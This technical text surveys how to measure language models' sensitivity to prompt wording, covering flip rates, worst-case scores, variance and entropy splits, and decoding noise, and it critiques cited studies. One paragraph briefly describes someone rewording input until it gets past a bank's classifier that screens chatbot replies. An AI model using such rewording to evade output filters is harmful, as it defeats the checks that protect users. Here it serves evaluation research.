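Another common score is the share of items on which at least one variant flips the label. It is a worst-case score because it takes the maximum over each item's variants, counting a flip as 1 and no flip as 0.

This share grows with the number of variants. If each of K variants flips independently with probability f, the chance of at least one flip is

1 − (1 − f)^K.

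With f = 5% and 12 variants, this is about 46%. But flips are rarely independent, since they concentrate on items with small margins. The table compares three invented datasets with an average flip rate of 5% each.

| Variants per item | Every item flips at 5% | Half the items flip at 10%, half never | 5% of items always flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 14% | 5% |
| 12 | 46% | 36% | 5% |
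| 50 | 92% | 50% | 5% |

For a given average flip rate, the share of items that flip at least once is highest when every item is equally prone to flip. So an evaluator can't convert one figure into the other without knowing how the flips are spread over items.

Any-flip shares are also comparable only when the number of variants is the same. *PSF-Med* averages 2.7 paraphrases per question for its Boston X-rays and 4.0 for its Spanish ones. If each paraphrase independently had a 10% chance of flipping the answer, three paraphrases would give an any-flip share of 27% and four would give 34%, although the model would be equally brittle in both cases. *PSF-Med* defines its flip rate as an any-flip share, but its main results are rates per paraphrase, which don't have this problem.

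### Why an average does not bound the worst case

A model can have a low average and still have a very bad worst case, because the bad variants may be rare. Hiremath and Hiremath miss this in a theorem meant to bound a model's worst-case risk.

They define risk as the expected loss when the model's own probabilities stand in for the truth. If each error costs 1, the risk at x is 1 minus the probability of the top label. Changing x to x′ can raise this risk by at most a constant L times the divergence D between the two predictions, and for total variation L is 1. Leaving aside two terms for entropy and ambiguity, this gives

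worst-case risk ≤ risk at x + L · max D,

where the maximum is over all permitted variants. They then replace max D with S, the average of D over Π, and keep the inequality sign.

That replacement is invalid. The average can't exceed the maximum, so the right-hand side gets smaller, and a number below the old right-hand side may be above the new one. The new bound is therefore tighter, and nothing in the proof supports it. Hiremath and Hiremath note in the proof that S is a lower bound on the maximum, but they mistakenly describe the result as a looser bound.

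The bound can fail if the average total variation replaces the maximum. Suppose a two-label model gives x the probabilities (1, 0), so its risk there is 0. Of 1,000 equally likely variants, 999 leave the prediction unchanged and one moves it to (0.5, 0.5), where the risk is 0.5. The maximum total variation is 0.5, so the original bound holds with equality. The average is 0.0005, so the new bound would require 0.5 ≤ 0.0005, which is false. The omitted terms don't change this, because the entropy at x is zero and the ambiguity term is also zero if the correct label is certain.

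The proof has a similar error in its entropy term. It replaces a subtracted quantity with one that is at least as large under the theorem's condition, which lowers the right-hand side again. The paper's guarantee for a model that abstains when its score is high relies on the same theorem, so that guarantee is also unproved.

The mean risk over variants is at most the risk at x plus L · S, where S is the average divergence. With K equally likely variants, the maximum divergence is at most K · S, because no single term can exceed the sum. This second bound is weak. It equals 1,000 × 0.0005 = 0.5 in the example above, and with more variants it soon exceeds 1 unless S is tiny.

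Even a correct version of the theorem would reveal little about real mistakes, because its definition of risk gives 0 when the model is certain of either label. A model that goes from (1, 0) to (0, 1) has reversed its prediction, but its risk is 0 both times.

### Averages and worst cases in practice

In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) measured both an average and a worst-case score on small text classifiers. Their average score is the share of robust pairs, where each pair consists of a sentence and a word from the vocabulary. A pair is robust if replacing any one word of the sentence with the vocabulary word never changes a correct prediction. Their worst-case score is the success rate of an attack that tries the 50 most disruptive words in every position and succeeds on a sentence if any one of those substitutions works.

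On AG News, a set of news stories with four topics, a BERT classifier was robust on 90.1% of pairs, but the attack flipped 82.7% of the sentences. One effective word was "online", which repeatedly turned business stories into technology stories. Retraining moved the two scores in different ways:

| Classifier and data | Training | Robust pairs | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, AG News | Standard | 90.1% | 82.7% |
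| BERT, AG News | With single-word changes | 94.1% | 33.7% |
| BERT, film reviews | Standard | 77.2% | 93.5% |
| BERT, film reviews | With another attack's examples | 76.2% | 69.3% |
| DistilBERT, film reviews | Standard | 72.7% | 73.2% |
| DistilBERT, film reviews | With single-word changes | 79.6% | 73.4% |

In the second pair of rows, the average got slightly worse while the worst case improved a lot. In the third pair, the average improved but the worst case did not.

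These measures reflect changes in a sentence's meaning as well as brittleness. The average includes every word in the vocabulary, and most of those words would change the sentence's meaning. The attack accepts only sentences that an embedding model rates as similar to the original, and annotators judged that 87% of its AG News sentences kept their label.

In *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text*, Chandler (2025) writes that one-tenth of 1% of the vocabulary accounts for almost half of all reversals in some applications. The corresponding figure from Xu and colleagues is that the top 0.1% of words could change the label of as many as 49.4% of the film reviews, which does not measure those words' share of all reversals.

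The argument for worst-case scores is strongest when someone is searching for a wording that the classifier gets wrong. Chandler gives the example of a bank that runs a classifier over its chatbot's replies to catch anything that sounds like financial advice. Anyone trying to get past this filter can keep rewording until a version gets through, so a low average flip rate offers little protection.

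In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) argued for worst-case scores even without an attacker, because ordinary users can't be expected to know which wording suits a model. They took a set of everyday requests, wrote ten paraphrases of each, and scored the replies by their estimated chance of beating GPT-4 Turbo's. Llama-2-70B-chat averaged 29.2% across all eleven wordings, but 9.4% on the worst wording of each request and 54.9% on the best. The argument applies to classifiers too, although the models are old now and the task was open-ended writing.

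The worst wording was also hard to predict. It was rarely the same for different models, and neither the probability a model assigned to the prompt nor its internal activations identified it reliably. When asked to choose between their own best and worst prompts, the models picked the better one at most 59% of the time.

A measured worst case is only the worst result among the variants tested. Cao and colleagues computed the lowest score for every possible subset of the eleven wordings. The lowest score averaged 29.2% for subsets of one wording, 14.0% for five and 9.9% for ten, and it was 9.4% for all eleven. They took this to mean that the score was levelling off, but the eleventh wording still lowered it by about 5% in relative terms, so the true minimum may be much lower.

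Averages have practical advantages over worst cases. A random sample of variants gives an unbiased estimate of an average, whatever the sample size, and invalid paraphrases distort an average less than a worst case. The lowest of several noisy scores would also fall below the average even if wording had no effect. If a system's users write naturally, an average over realistic wordings estimates how often they will see a changed answer. It makes sense to report the average together with the worst case for a fixed number of variants.

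"Worst case" can mean two things. Romanou and colleagues find the edit that lowers performance most across a whole benchmark, whereas Cao and colleagues find the worst wording separately for each item. Suppose a model classifies only the first of two items correctly with one template, and only the second with another. Accuracy is 50% with either template, but zero if each item is scored on its own worst template.

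Faghih and colleagues use the best case instead, counting the questions a model gets right under at least one wording. They treat this as a sign of knowledge the model can't reliably retrieve, arguing that it is very unlikely to guess a free-form answer correctly. That argument fails for a classifier with few labels. With two labels, random guesses made independently for each of nine wordings would be right at least once on 99.8% of items.

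### Net and gross change

Many robustness studies report only the drop in accuracy. Let a be the share of items that go from correct to incorrect under rewording, and b the share that go from incorrect to correct. The drop in accuracy is a − b, but the share of items whose correctness changes is a + b. If 8% of items become incorrect and 6% become correct, accuracy falls by only 2 points although correctness has changed on 14% of items.

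The flip rate is therefore at least as large as the drop. For example, Llama-3.1-8B's answers may have changed under paraphrasing even though its average drop was 0.0 points.

The same drop in accuracy can be consistent with a wide range of gross change, the share of questions a model gets right in one wording and wrong in the other. In October 2025, Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, gave two 7-billion-parameter models about 300 questions from each half of ARC, a benchmark of school science. Each model answered every question in its original wording and in one paraphrase, with the options unchanged and random sampling off. The gross change for each model is at least the difference between its two accuracies and at most the sum of its two error rates, which it would reach if the model never got both wordings wrong.

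| Model and question set | Original accuracy | Paraphrase accuracy | Possible share of items that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Easy | 90% | 84% | 6% to 26% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Challenge | 89% | 83% | 7% to 28% |
| Mistral-7B, Easy | 84% | 74% | 10% to 42% |
| Mistral-7B, Challenge | 75% | 69% | 6% to 56% |

(The reported drop for Qwen on Challenge is 7 points because of rounding.)

Navarro Carranza reports that most changes were from correct to incorrect and that a "nontrivial minority" were from incorrect to correct, but gives no count. If that minority were a quarter of the changes, the total share of answers that changed would be twice the drop in accuracy, or about 20% for Mistral on the Easy set.

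The paraphrases add further uncertainty. The automatic checks tested only whether a paraphrase was long enough and differed from the original, and a manual inspection found some that added or lost information, which probably inflates the drop. When three retries failed, the original question replaced the paraphrase, which guarantees no change and pulls the drop towards zero. Each model answered paraphrases written by the other, so the two were tested on different transformation distributions. Mistral's larger drop on the Easy set may be partly due to Qwen's writing, or to chance, since there were few questions.

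The direction of the changes is also evidence about their cause. Navarro Carranza suggests that models may have memorised the original questions. Memorisation should help on the original wording, so paraphrasing should turn many right answers wrong and few wrong answers right. Faghih and colleagues found many changes in both directions, and argue that memorisation can't be the whole explanation.

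Accuracy can stay the same even when many labels change. Qwen-3 1.7B's most common label across wordings differed from its label for the original wording on 89 of 385 factual questions. Its accuracy was 16.9% with either set of labels, because it gained as many correct answers as it lost.

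## Separating the effect of wording from hard items and unsure models

A model's answers vary across a dataset for reasons unrelated to wording. Some items are hard, and the model gets them wrong however they are phrased. On others, the model is unsure and divides its probability among several labels in every phrasing. An evaluator can separate the effect of wording from that of hard items by splitting the variance in correctness, and from the model's uncertainty by splitting the entropy of its predictions.

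### Splitting the variance in correctness

Score each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. For one item, let θ be the share of its wordings that the model answers correctly. The average of θ over items is the model's accuracy, A. A score of 0 or 1 with mean A has variance A − A². Subtracting and adding the average of θ² gives

A − A² = (E[θ] − E[θ²]) + (E[θ²] − A²),

which is the same as

A(1 − A) = E[θ(1 − θ)] + Var(θ).

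The term E[θ(1 − θ)] is the within-item variance, which is how much correctness varies across wordings of the same item. Var(θ) is the variance between items, which is how much harder some items are than others for this model. An item that the model always gets wrong adds nothing to the within-item variance.

Srikanth and colleagues define paraphrastic consistency, P_C, as the probability that a model is either right on both or wrong on both of two wordings of one problem. Two wordings drawn at random are both right with probability θ² and both wrong with probability (1 − θ)². These add up to 1 − 2θ(1 − θ), so averaging over items gives

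P_C = 1 − 2 · E[θ(1 − θ)].

Consistency is therefore one minus twice the within-item variance. With two labels, 1 − P_C is also the flip rate over pairs of wordings.

Their example is a model with 80% accuracy. Its total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, but that can come from very different patterns of error:

| Pattern | Within-item variance | Variance between items | P_C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of items always right, 20% always wrong | 0 | 0.16 | 1 |
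| Half of items always right, half right in 60% of wordings | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| Every item right in 80% of wordings | 0.16 | 0 | 0.68 |

You can't tell these patterns apart with an ordinary test set, because it has only one wording per item. When the model gets a question wrong in the top row, it also gets every other wording of that question wrong, whereas in the bottom row it gets some of the other wordings right.

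Srikanth and colleagues also divide the within-item variance by the total variance to get the share of variance due to wording. This share equals the probability that two answers to the same item differ in correctness, 1 − P_C, divided by the probability that two answers drawn at random from the whole dataset differ in correctness, 2A(1 − A).

They based their measure on correctness rather than the model's confidence because low confidence could mean either that the model misread the problem or that it understood the problem but couldn't solve it. As a result, the measure misses probability shifts that don't change the answer and changes from one wrong label to another.

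### Results on older models

Srikanth and colleagues measured consistency on ParaNLU, their set of hand-checked human paraphrases. The models they tested are all old, so the results are mostly of historical interest. The table covers the problems built from SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The last two columns follow from the accuracy and consistency that Srikanth and colleagues report.

| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Correctness differs between two wordings | Share of variance due to wording |
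|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 52.6% | 80.9% | 19.1% | 38% |
| BiLSTM | 60.4% | 74.2% | 25.8% | 54% |
| RoBERTa | 84.6% | 90.1% | 9.9% | 38% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 80.5% | 84.1% | 15.9% | 51% |
| GPT-3 Curie | 51.3% | 88.0% | 12.0% | 24% |

GPT-3 Curie was almost as consistent as RoBERTa, but its accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. On another part of ParaNLU, where the model chooses the more plausible of two explanations, the bag-of-words model and the BiLSTM (an older kind of neural network) were 100% consistent and about 52% accurate. A model that always picks the same option would get scores like these.

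These figures also depend on the mix of items. The researchers chose problems spread evenly from low to high RoBERTa confidence, so their set had far more borderline cases than a normal test set. RoBERTa's consistency was 74.8% on that set and rose to 90.1% when they reweighted the items to match the original test set. Consistency scores from two datasets are therefore hard to compare, even for one model.

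They then varied the training. Models in the RoBERTa family became more accurate and more consistent as their general pretraining text grew from 1 million to about 30 billion tokens. Most of the drop in wording's share of the variance had occurred by 100 million tokens. Training on the task itself had the opposite effect on consistency. With 5% of the task examples or fewer, RoBERTa gave every problem the same label, so it was highly consistent and about 50% accurate. With more examples, it learned to tell problems apart, and its consistency fell.

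The model may be inconsistent because the original problems contain accidental clues. For instance, crowdworkers may use certain words more often in sentences with a particular label, and a paraphrase can remove those words. To test this, the researchers trained a second model on only the final sentence of each problem, and separated the problems it could label correctly from those it could not. The full model was inconsistent on both groups. On the problems the second model could not label, the full model's consistency was between 84.0% and 93.5%, depending on the data source, so such clues can't explain all of the inconsistency.

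### Correcting for a small number of wordings

The formula for P_C assumes that θ is known, but the evaluator has to estimate it from K wordings. Using that estimate directly overstates the model's consistency, because 1/K of the pairs compare a wording with itself. Multiplying the within-item variance by K/(K − 1) corrects this.

For the film review, this correction accounts for the earlier difference between 0.44 and 0.67. ParaNLU has about eight paraphrases per problem, so the correction is small there. If the published figures omit it, applying it would lower a consistency of 0.90 to 0.886.

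Wang (2025) explains in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that testing more items doesn't remove the error. Each item's estimate is too low by the same factor on average, so the mean over a million items is also too low by that factor. The variance between items needs to be corrected downward instead, because an item's measured θ varies by chance even if all items are equally hard. Wang studied repeated answers to one prompt rather than paraphrases, and tested this by comparing two models on MATH-500 with five answers per question. Without the correction, the relative error was about 70% even with 2,000 resampled questions.

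The corrected figures can fall outside the range possible for the true values. If a model gets exactly four of five wordings right on every item, its corrected consistency is 0.60, below the theoretical minimum of 0.68 for 80% accuracy. The estimated variance between items is −0.04, although a true variance can't be negative. Such an even result is unlikely if each answer has an independent 80% chance of being right, because some items would then score five out of five and others three.

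The correction applies when the wordings are a random sample from a larger set that the evaluator cares about. An evaluator who cares only about a fixed list of templates and tests all of them already knows θ for that list.

### Scoring a model by its share of variance

Romanou and colleagues use the share of variance due to wording as the main score in Brittlebench. For each benchmark they calculate the within-item variance and the total variance, then add each of them up over benchmarks before dividing:

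brittleness score = (sum of within-item variances) / (sum of total variances).

For most of their open-weight models, this score was roughly one half.

The score shows whether wording or difficulty accounts for more of the variation in a model's results, but it doesn't show how often rewording changes them. Two invented models illustrate the difference:

| Model | Accuracy | Within-item variance | Total variance | Brittleness score | Correctness differs between two wordings |
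|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 98% | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 2% |
| Weak | 60% | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 12% |

The strong model scores as twice as brittle, although rewording changes the weak model's correctness six times as often. The strong model makes so few errors that its total variance is tiny, so wording accounts for half of that variance but rarely changes whether an answer is correct. The same reversal occurs in the ParaNLU results, where wording's share of the variance is 38% for RoBERTa and 24% for GPT-3 Curie, but rewording changed RoBERTa's correctness less often.

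Summing the variances before dividing also gives more weight to benchmarks where a model's accuracy is near 50%. If the two rows were one model's results on two benchmarks, its score would be 0.07/0.26, or 0.27, close to the score on the harder benchmark, whereas the plain average of the two shares is 0.375.

A high score can also come from a single bad edit. If a model answers every item correctly under eleven edits and incorrectly under a twelfth, all items have the same θ, so there is no variance between them and the score is 1. A model that fails each item under just one edit, but a different edit from item to item, also scores 1. A developer could fix the first model by avoiding one format, but this would not fix the second. Reporting accuracy for each edit distinguishes the two cases, and reporting the within-item variance alongside the score shows how much correctness varies across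 edits.

### When the model samples its answers

So far each wording has had one answer. If the model draws its answers at random from its predictive distribution, the within-item variance also includes the model's own uncertainty. Romanou and colleagues derive a further split that separates the two. Let q be the probability of a correct answer to one wording. Then, for a single item,

θ(1 − θ) = Var(q) + E[q(1 − q)],

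where the variance and the average are taken over wordings. Var(q) is the effect of wording. The other term is the randomness that would remain if the wording never changed.

In the film-review example, q is 0.60, 0.45 and 0.40 for the three wordings. The variance of q is 0.007, and the average of q(1 − q) is 0.243. Wording therefore accounts for about 3% of the variance in sampled answers. If the model always gives its top label, the within-item variance is 0.222, and all of it comes from wording.

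Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so they could not estimate the random part of the variation, which takes repeated runs. They assume it is small because their models answered almost deterministically, and they describe their estimate of the effect of wording as an upper bound.

### Sensitivity as the entropy of an average

Errica and colleagues base their measure of sensitivity on entropy. The entropy of a distribution p is

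H(p) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y).

The entropy of a model's predictive distribution is zero when the model is certain of one label and reaches its maximum, ln C, when all C labels are equally likely. One measure of sensitivity on a single item averages the predictive distributions over all wordings, takes the entropy of the average, and divides it by ln C, giving a score from 0 to 1.

For the film review, the average distribution over the three wordings is 0.483 positive, 0.383 neutral and 0.133 negative. Its entropy is 0.988 nats, and dividing by ln 3 gives a sensitivity of about 0.90. Paraphrases A and B shift only 0.15 and 0.20 of the probability, so this score makes the model look more brittle than it is.

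Most of the score comes from the model's uncertainty about each wording. Write p_k for the distribution given wording k and p̄ for the average over wordings. Since p̄ is the mean of the p_k,

H(p̄) = −mean over k of Σ p_k(y) ln p̄(y).

Replacing ln p̄(y) with ln p_k(y) − ln [p_k(y)/p̄(y)] splits this into two parts:

H(p̄) = mean of H(p_k) + mean of KL(p_k ‖ p̄).

The mean of H(p_k) is the model's average uncertainty when the wording is fixed. The mean KL divergence is the mutual information between wording and label, which measures how much knowing the wording helps to predict the label. It is zero if every wording gives the same distribution. With two wordings, it equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their distributions.

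| Part | Film review (nats) |
|---|---|
| Mean entropy for a fixed wording | 0.963 |
| Mutual information between wording and label | 0.024 |
| Entropy of the average | 0.988 |

Wording contributes about 2.5% of the entropy (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding). Models that behave in opposite ways can therefore have the same sensitivity score. For example, a model scores 1 if it gives three labels equal probability under every wording, in which case wording contributes none of the entropy, but it also scores 1 if it is certain of a different label for each of three wordings, in which case wording contributes all of it.

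Errica and colleagues acknowledge that a random predictor would have a sensitivity of about 1. They define output uncertainty separately, as the entropy for a fixed prompt. By their formula, average output uncertainty is one of the two parts of the entropy they use to measure sensitivity, which contradicts their claim that the two are orthogonal.

In their experiments, however, this problem disappears because they set the temperature to zero and fixed the random seed. Each prompt gave a single label with almost no randomness, so its distribution puts all the probability on that label and has zero entropy. Only the mutual information remains. Scored this way, the film review has two votes for positive and one for neutral, and its sensitivity of 0.58 comes entirely from wording.

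The score is below 0.90, but the part due to wording has grown from 0.024 to 0.637 nats. Reducing each prediction to its top label, as a flip count does, discards the model's uncertainty and exaggerates small shifts near a decision boundary. The mutual information between wording and the full probabilities avoids both problems.

Dividing by ln C also makes the sensitivity depend on the number of classes. If 29 of 30 wordings give one label and one gives another, the sensitivity is 0.21 with two classes but 0.055 with fourteen. The five datasets in the study have between two and fourteen classes, so a lower score on one of them doesn't necessarily mean fewer changed answers.

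Comparisons within a dataset are safer. Across 30 wordings of a simple task description, sensitivity on CommitmentBank, a three-class dataset, was 0.018 for Llama-3-70B and 0.203 for Mixtral-8x7B. Describing each class in detail reduced Mixtral's sensitivity to 0.013 and raised its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 0.672 to 0.788.

### Estimating the split from sampled answers

An evaluator who can see only generated answers can separate the two parts by sampling several answers to each of several paraphrases. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) do this for factual questions in *Mapping from Meaning*. They convert each answer to an embedding, compute the variance of each coordinate across all the answers, and add up these variances. The total again splits into the average variance within a paraphrase and the variance between the paraphrases' means. Their prompt sensitivity ratio is the variance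 between paraphrases divided by the total.

Using variance instead of entropy makes little difference for a fixed set of labels. If each label in the film-review example has its own coordinate, equal to 1 for that label and 0 otherwise, the total variance is 0.602. Wording contributes 0.017 of it, or about 3%.

Estimating that 3% from a few answers is difficult. Even if a model ignores wording completely, the mean of n sampled answers varies by chance, with 1/n of the variance of a single answer. With many paraphrases, a model whose true share is s should therefore get a ratio of about

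s + (1 − s)/n.

With four answers per wording, a model with the film review's true share would score about 27%. Wang's correction removes this error. Cox and colleagues don't subtract it, but they give 1/n as a baseline and interpret only the amount above it.

They compared two 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, the base model and the chat model trained further on human feedback. Each model gave 12 answers to each of 2,000 questions, half from the TriviaQA dataset and half from Natural Questions.

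| Paraphrases × answers to each | Baseline | TriviaQA, base | TriviaQA, chat | Natural Questions, base | Natural Questions, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 6 | 16.7% | 34.0% | 38.0% | 25.5% | 32.1% |
| 3 × 4 | 25.0% | 38.0% | 40.7% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 4 × 3 | 33.3% | 44.2% | 46.3% | 40.3% | 43.9% |
| 6 × 2 | 50.0% | 52.8% | 53.5% | 53.4% | 54.6% |

Cox and colleagues conclude that the chat model is more sensitive to wording, but their formula may have created some of the difference. They divide the variation between paraphrases by the total variation, and to avoid dividing by zero, they add a small constant to the first and twice that constant to the second. A question on which all 12 answers agree then gets a ratio of one half, although it shows no sensitivity to wording. If the table averages this ratio over questions, a model that repeats itself more often gets a higher score, and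 training on human feedback can make a model repeat itself more.

The results fit this explanation fairly well. With two answers per paraphrase, the baseline is also one half, so questions with identical answers no longer raise the average. The gap between the models then falls from 4.0 to 0.7 points on TriviaQA and from 6.6 to 1.2 on Natural Questions. By the formula for s, a real difference in sensitivity should have shrunk by only 40%.

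The study also found that paraphrasing helps predict errors. For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, the researchers measured the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher total variance than a randomly chosen right one. It was 83.5% with 12 answers to one wording and 87.4% with three answers to each of four paraphrases. For Llama 2 on the same dataset, spreading 12 answers over six paraphrases raised it from 79.2% to 83.6% for the chat model, but only from 87.5% to 88.1% for the base model. An answer to a new paraphrase therefore improved error prediction more than another answer to the same one, at least for the models trained to chat.

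### Which part is epistemic?

Researchers disagree about what to call the two parts. The usual terms are aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity or noise in the input that no better model could remove, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model hasn't learned. In the standard method, an evaluator gives the same input to several models and treats the mutual information between model and label as epistemic, because the models' predictions differ where training hasn't determined the answer.

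Cox and colleagues vary the paraphrase instead of the model but keep the same names for the parts of the uncertainty, so they call the part due to wording epistemic. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) also classifies uncertainty from prompt templates as epistemic, on the grounds that choosing a better template reduces it.

Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2025) do the reverse in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*. Following Hou and colleagues, they vary the interpretation of the question, and call the mutual information aleatoric and the remaining entropy epistemic. Their example is "Who's won the most World Series in baseball?", which could be about a team or a player. If the answer changes depending on which one the question specifies, the uncertainty comes from the question.

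The mathematics gives no reason to prefer either set of names. Walha and colleagues prove that any concave measure of uncertainty splits in this way, whatever the evaluator varies. For a concave measure, the uncertainty of an average is at least the average uncertainty, and the difference is the part due to whatever varied. Entropy and A(1 − A) are both concave, so the split of correctness is another case of the same result, with items varying instead of wordings.

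The two sides mostly vary different things. A good model should respond to a clarification such as "which team", because it changes the meaning of an ambiguous question and may change the correct answer. A paraphrase shouldn't affect a good model's output, since it leaves the question as ambiguous as it was. A better model would therefore not show the effect of paraphrasing, which is a reason to call that effect epistemic. The remaining uncertainty may be epistemic too, since a model that divides its probability between two dates for a battle in every wording may not know the date.

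The name matters because it suggests a remedy. In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) use a third term, "input ambiguity", for the entropy of a model's answers across five paraphrases, with random sampling off. They recommend asking the user to clarify when this entropy is high. One of their example questions, which asks which Lloyd Webber musical premiered in the US on 10 December 1993, scores 0.72 nats. The user would have little to clarify because the question already seems clear, so the disagreement is better evidence of brittleness than of ambiguity.

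Sometimes a model seems brittle because the prompt is unclear. Errica and colleagues ranked questions from TREC, a dataset that sorts questions by the kind of answer they need, by Llama-3's sensitivity to wording. The ten most sensitive questions were all about dates, such as "When was the telephone invented?", and their correct class was Number. The researchers then added a sentence to the prompt explaining that dates count as numbers. Across 30 wordings of the prompt, correct answers to these ten questions rose from 152 to 259 out of 300, a larger gain than selecting the most sensitive questions could explain. Much of the apparent brittleness came from the prompt's failure to define the class. But the model still classified the question of when John F. Kennedy was elected president correctly in only 15 of the 30 wordings, even though the added sentence had removed the ambiguity.

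## Decoding noise, answer extraction and sampling error

A label can seem to depend on wording because the model draws its answers at random, a program misreads the reply, or the test has too few items to give a precise rate.

### How often answers change when the input doesn't

If a model draws two labels from the film review's original distribution (0.60, 0.30, 0.10), they match with probability 0.60² + 0.30² + 0.10² = 0.46. They disagree 54% of the time, even though the input is the same. This disagreement rate is the noise floor, and evaluators estimate it by running unchanged inputs more than once.

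A draw for the original and a draw for paraphrase B disagree 60% of the time, so most of that rate is noise. For any two distributions p and q,

expected flip rate = average of the two noise floors + ½ Σ [p(y) − q(y)]².

*Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) derives the two-label case, where the last term is the square of the change in one label's probability. A change of 0.10 in that probability adds only 0.01 to the flip rate, so a flip rate close to the floor is not evidence that a model is stable.

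The formula also requires the floor for both wordings. Paraphrase A has a floor of 63.5%, and its draws disagree with the original's 60.5% of the time. By the formula, wording adds 1.75 points for A and 4 for B. Subtracting only the original's 54% would give 6.5 and 6 points and rank the paraphrases in the wrong order. That subtraction can also give a negative result. A variant with probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 would disagree with the original 44% of the time, below the original's floor, even though its total variation distance from the original is 0.30.

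In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) therefore gave 25 models that grade other models' text two wordings of each instruction, ran each one twice, and subtracted the agreement between repeats from the agreement between wordings. They don't interpret the difference when a model agrees with itself on fewer than 90% of items, because heavy noise hides the effect of wording. For example, paraphrase B always flips the label if the model gives its top label, but adds only 4 points if the model samples.

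Yang and colleagues use a permutation test instead. They draw ten answers to the original prompt and ten to the altered one, then shuffle the answers between the two groups thousands of times. If the alteration has no effect, the real grouping should look like one of the shuffled ones.

Floors differ widely between models and tasks. *Instability Floors* ran 16 invented patient cases through six models, up to ten times each with nothing changed, and recorded six yes/no decisions per case. Two runs of the same model disagreed on between 2.5% and 23.7% of decisions. Claude Haiku 4.5's disagreement rate averaged 8.7%, but ranged from 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. An evaluator therefore has to measure the floor for the model, task and settings under test.

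### Why temperature zero doesn't always remove the noise

At a temperature of zero, the model always picks its most probable token, so identical inputs should give identical answers. *Instability Floors* found that this setting removed all disagreement between repeated runs for three of the four models run locally, and reduced it from 23.8% to 2.7% for the fourth. A model on a commercial server still gave different answers in 22 of 960 comparisons.

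The cause is that computers round intermediate results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the last digit of the sum. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0, which have two different sums in a common 16-bit format, depending on the order. Servers process many requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of addition. The company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by Willison (2025), names varying server load as the main reason that answers differ. Users can't control the batch size, because it depends on other people's requests.

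Rounding matters only when two tokens are nearly tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small Qwen model on the same text, once alone and once in a batch of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions (0.19%), and at all 62 the top two raw scores were within 0.05 of each other. Running the text alone a second time changed nothing, so a rerun under identical conditions can show a noise floor of zero that doesn't hold on a busy server. Exact ties also occur, because 16-bit precision can round two nearby scores to the same value. Felicio found them at a median of 1.16% of positions.

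A label that follows a long chain of reasoning can change if any earlier token does, whereas a label read from the next token can change at only one position. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. For one reasoning model, the standard deviation of accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, was 9.15 points with 16-bit arithmetic and zero with 32-bit. Higher precision uses more memory and computing time. Another remedy is software that keeps the order of addition the same for every batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% with this software.

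### Wording compared with reruns

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, measured both kinds of change on 150 tasks in which a model has to call the right software function. They ran each model ten times with the prompt unchanged and five times with each of four rewordings, all at temperature zero. They conclude that rewording causes far more variation than rerunning, with standard deviations 11 to 58 times as large. But the standard deviation for reruns describes the score on the whole benchmark, while the one for rewordings describes individual tasks, so the ratio means little. Their published figures can be converted to the share of tasks whose correctness differs between two runs:

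| Model | Same wording | Two different wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.1% | 0.9% to 3.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | about 1.0% | 0.3% to 1.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | about 1.3% | 2.7% to 4.4% |

Rewording the prompt clearly matters for the smallest model and probably for Gemini. For Llama-3.3-70B, rewording changed about as many results as rerunning the same prompt.

This is why Romanou and colleagues, who ran each prompt once, could give only an upper bound for the effect of wording. The bound is probably close to the real effect when that effect is large, but if rewording changes only 1% or 2% of answers, noise could account for most of those changes. The noise floor is also an estimate, and *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), which reports that 5.37% of results changed between two runs, notes that a different pair of runs might have given another figure.

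### When the scoring rule makes the difference

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported brittleness comes from how researchers score answers. They tested seven models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on three multiple-choice benchmarks and three with free-form answers. They put every question into 12 templates that differed in the instruction, the option labels or the requested answer format. They scored the replies with the usual automatic rules where these existed. They also gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and had it judge whether the two answers matched.

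The largest contrast was for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, where the standard deviation of accuracy across templates was 0.28 under the usual rule and 0.005 with the judge. Rankings also became steadier, with the average rank correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92 for the four open-weight models on that benchmark.

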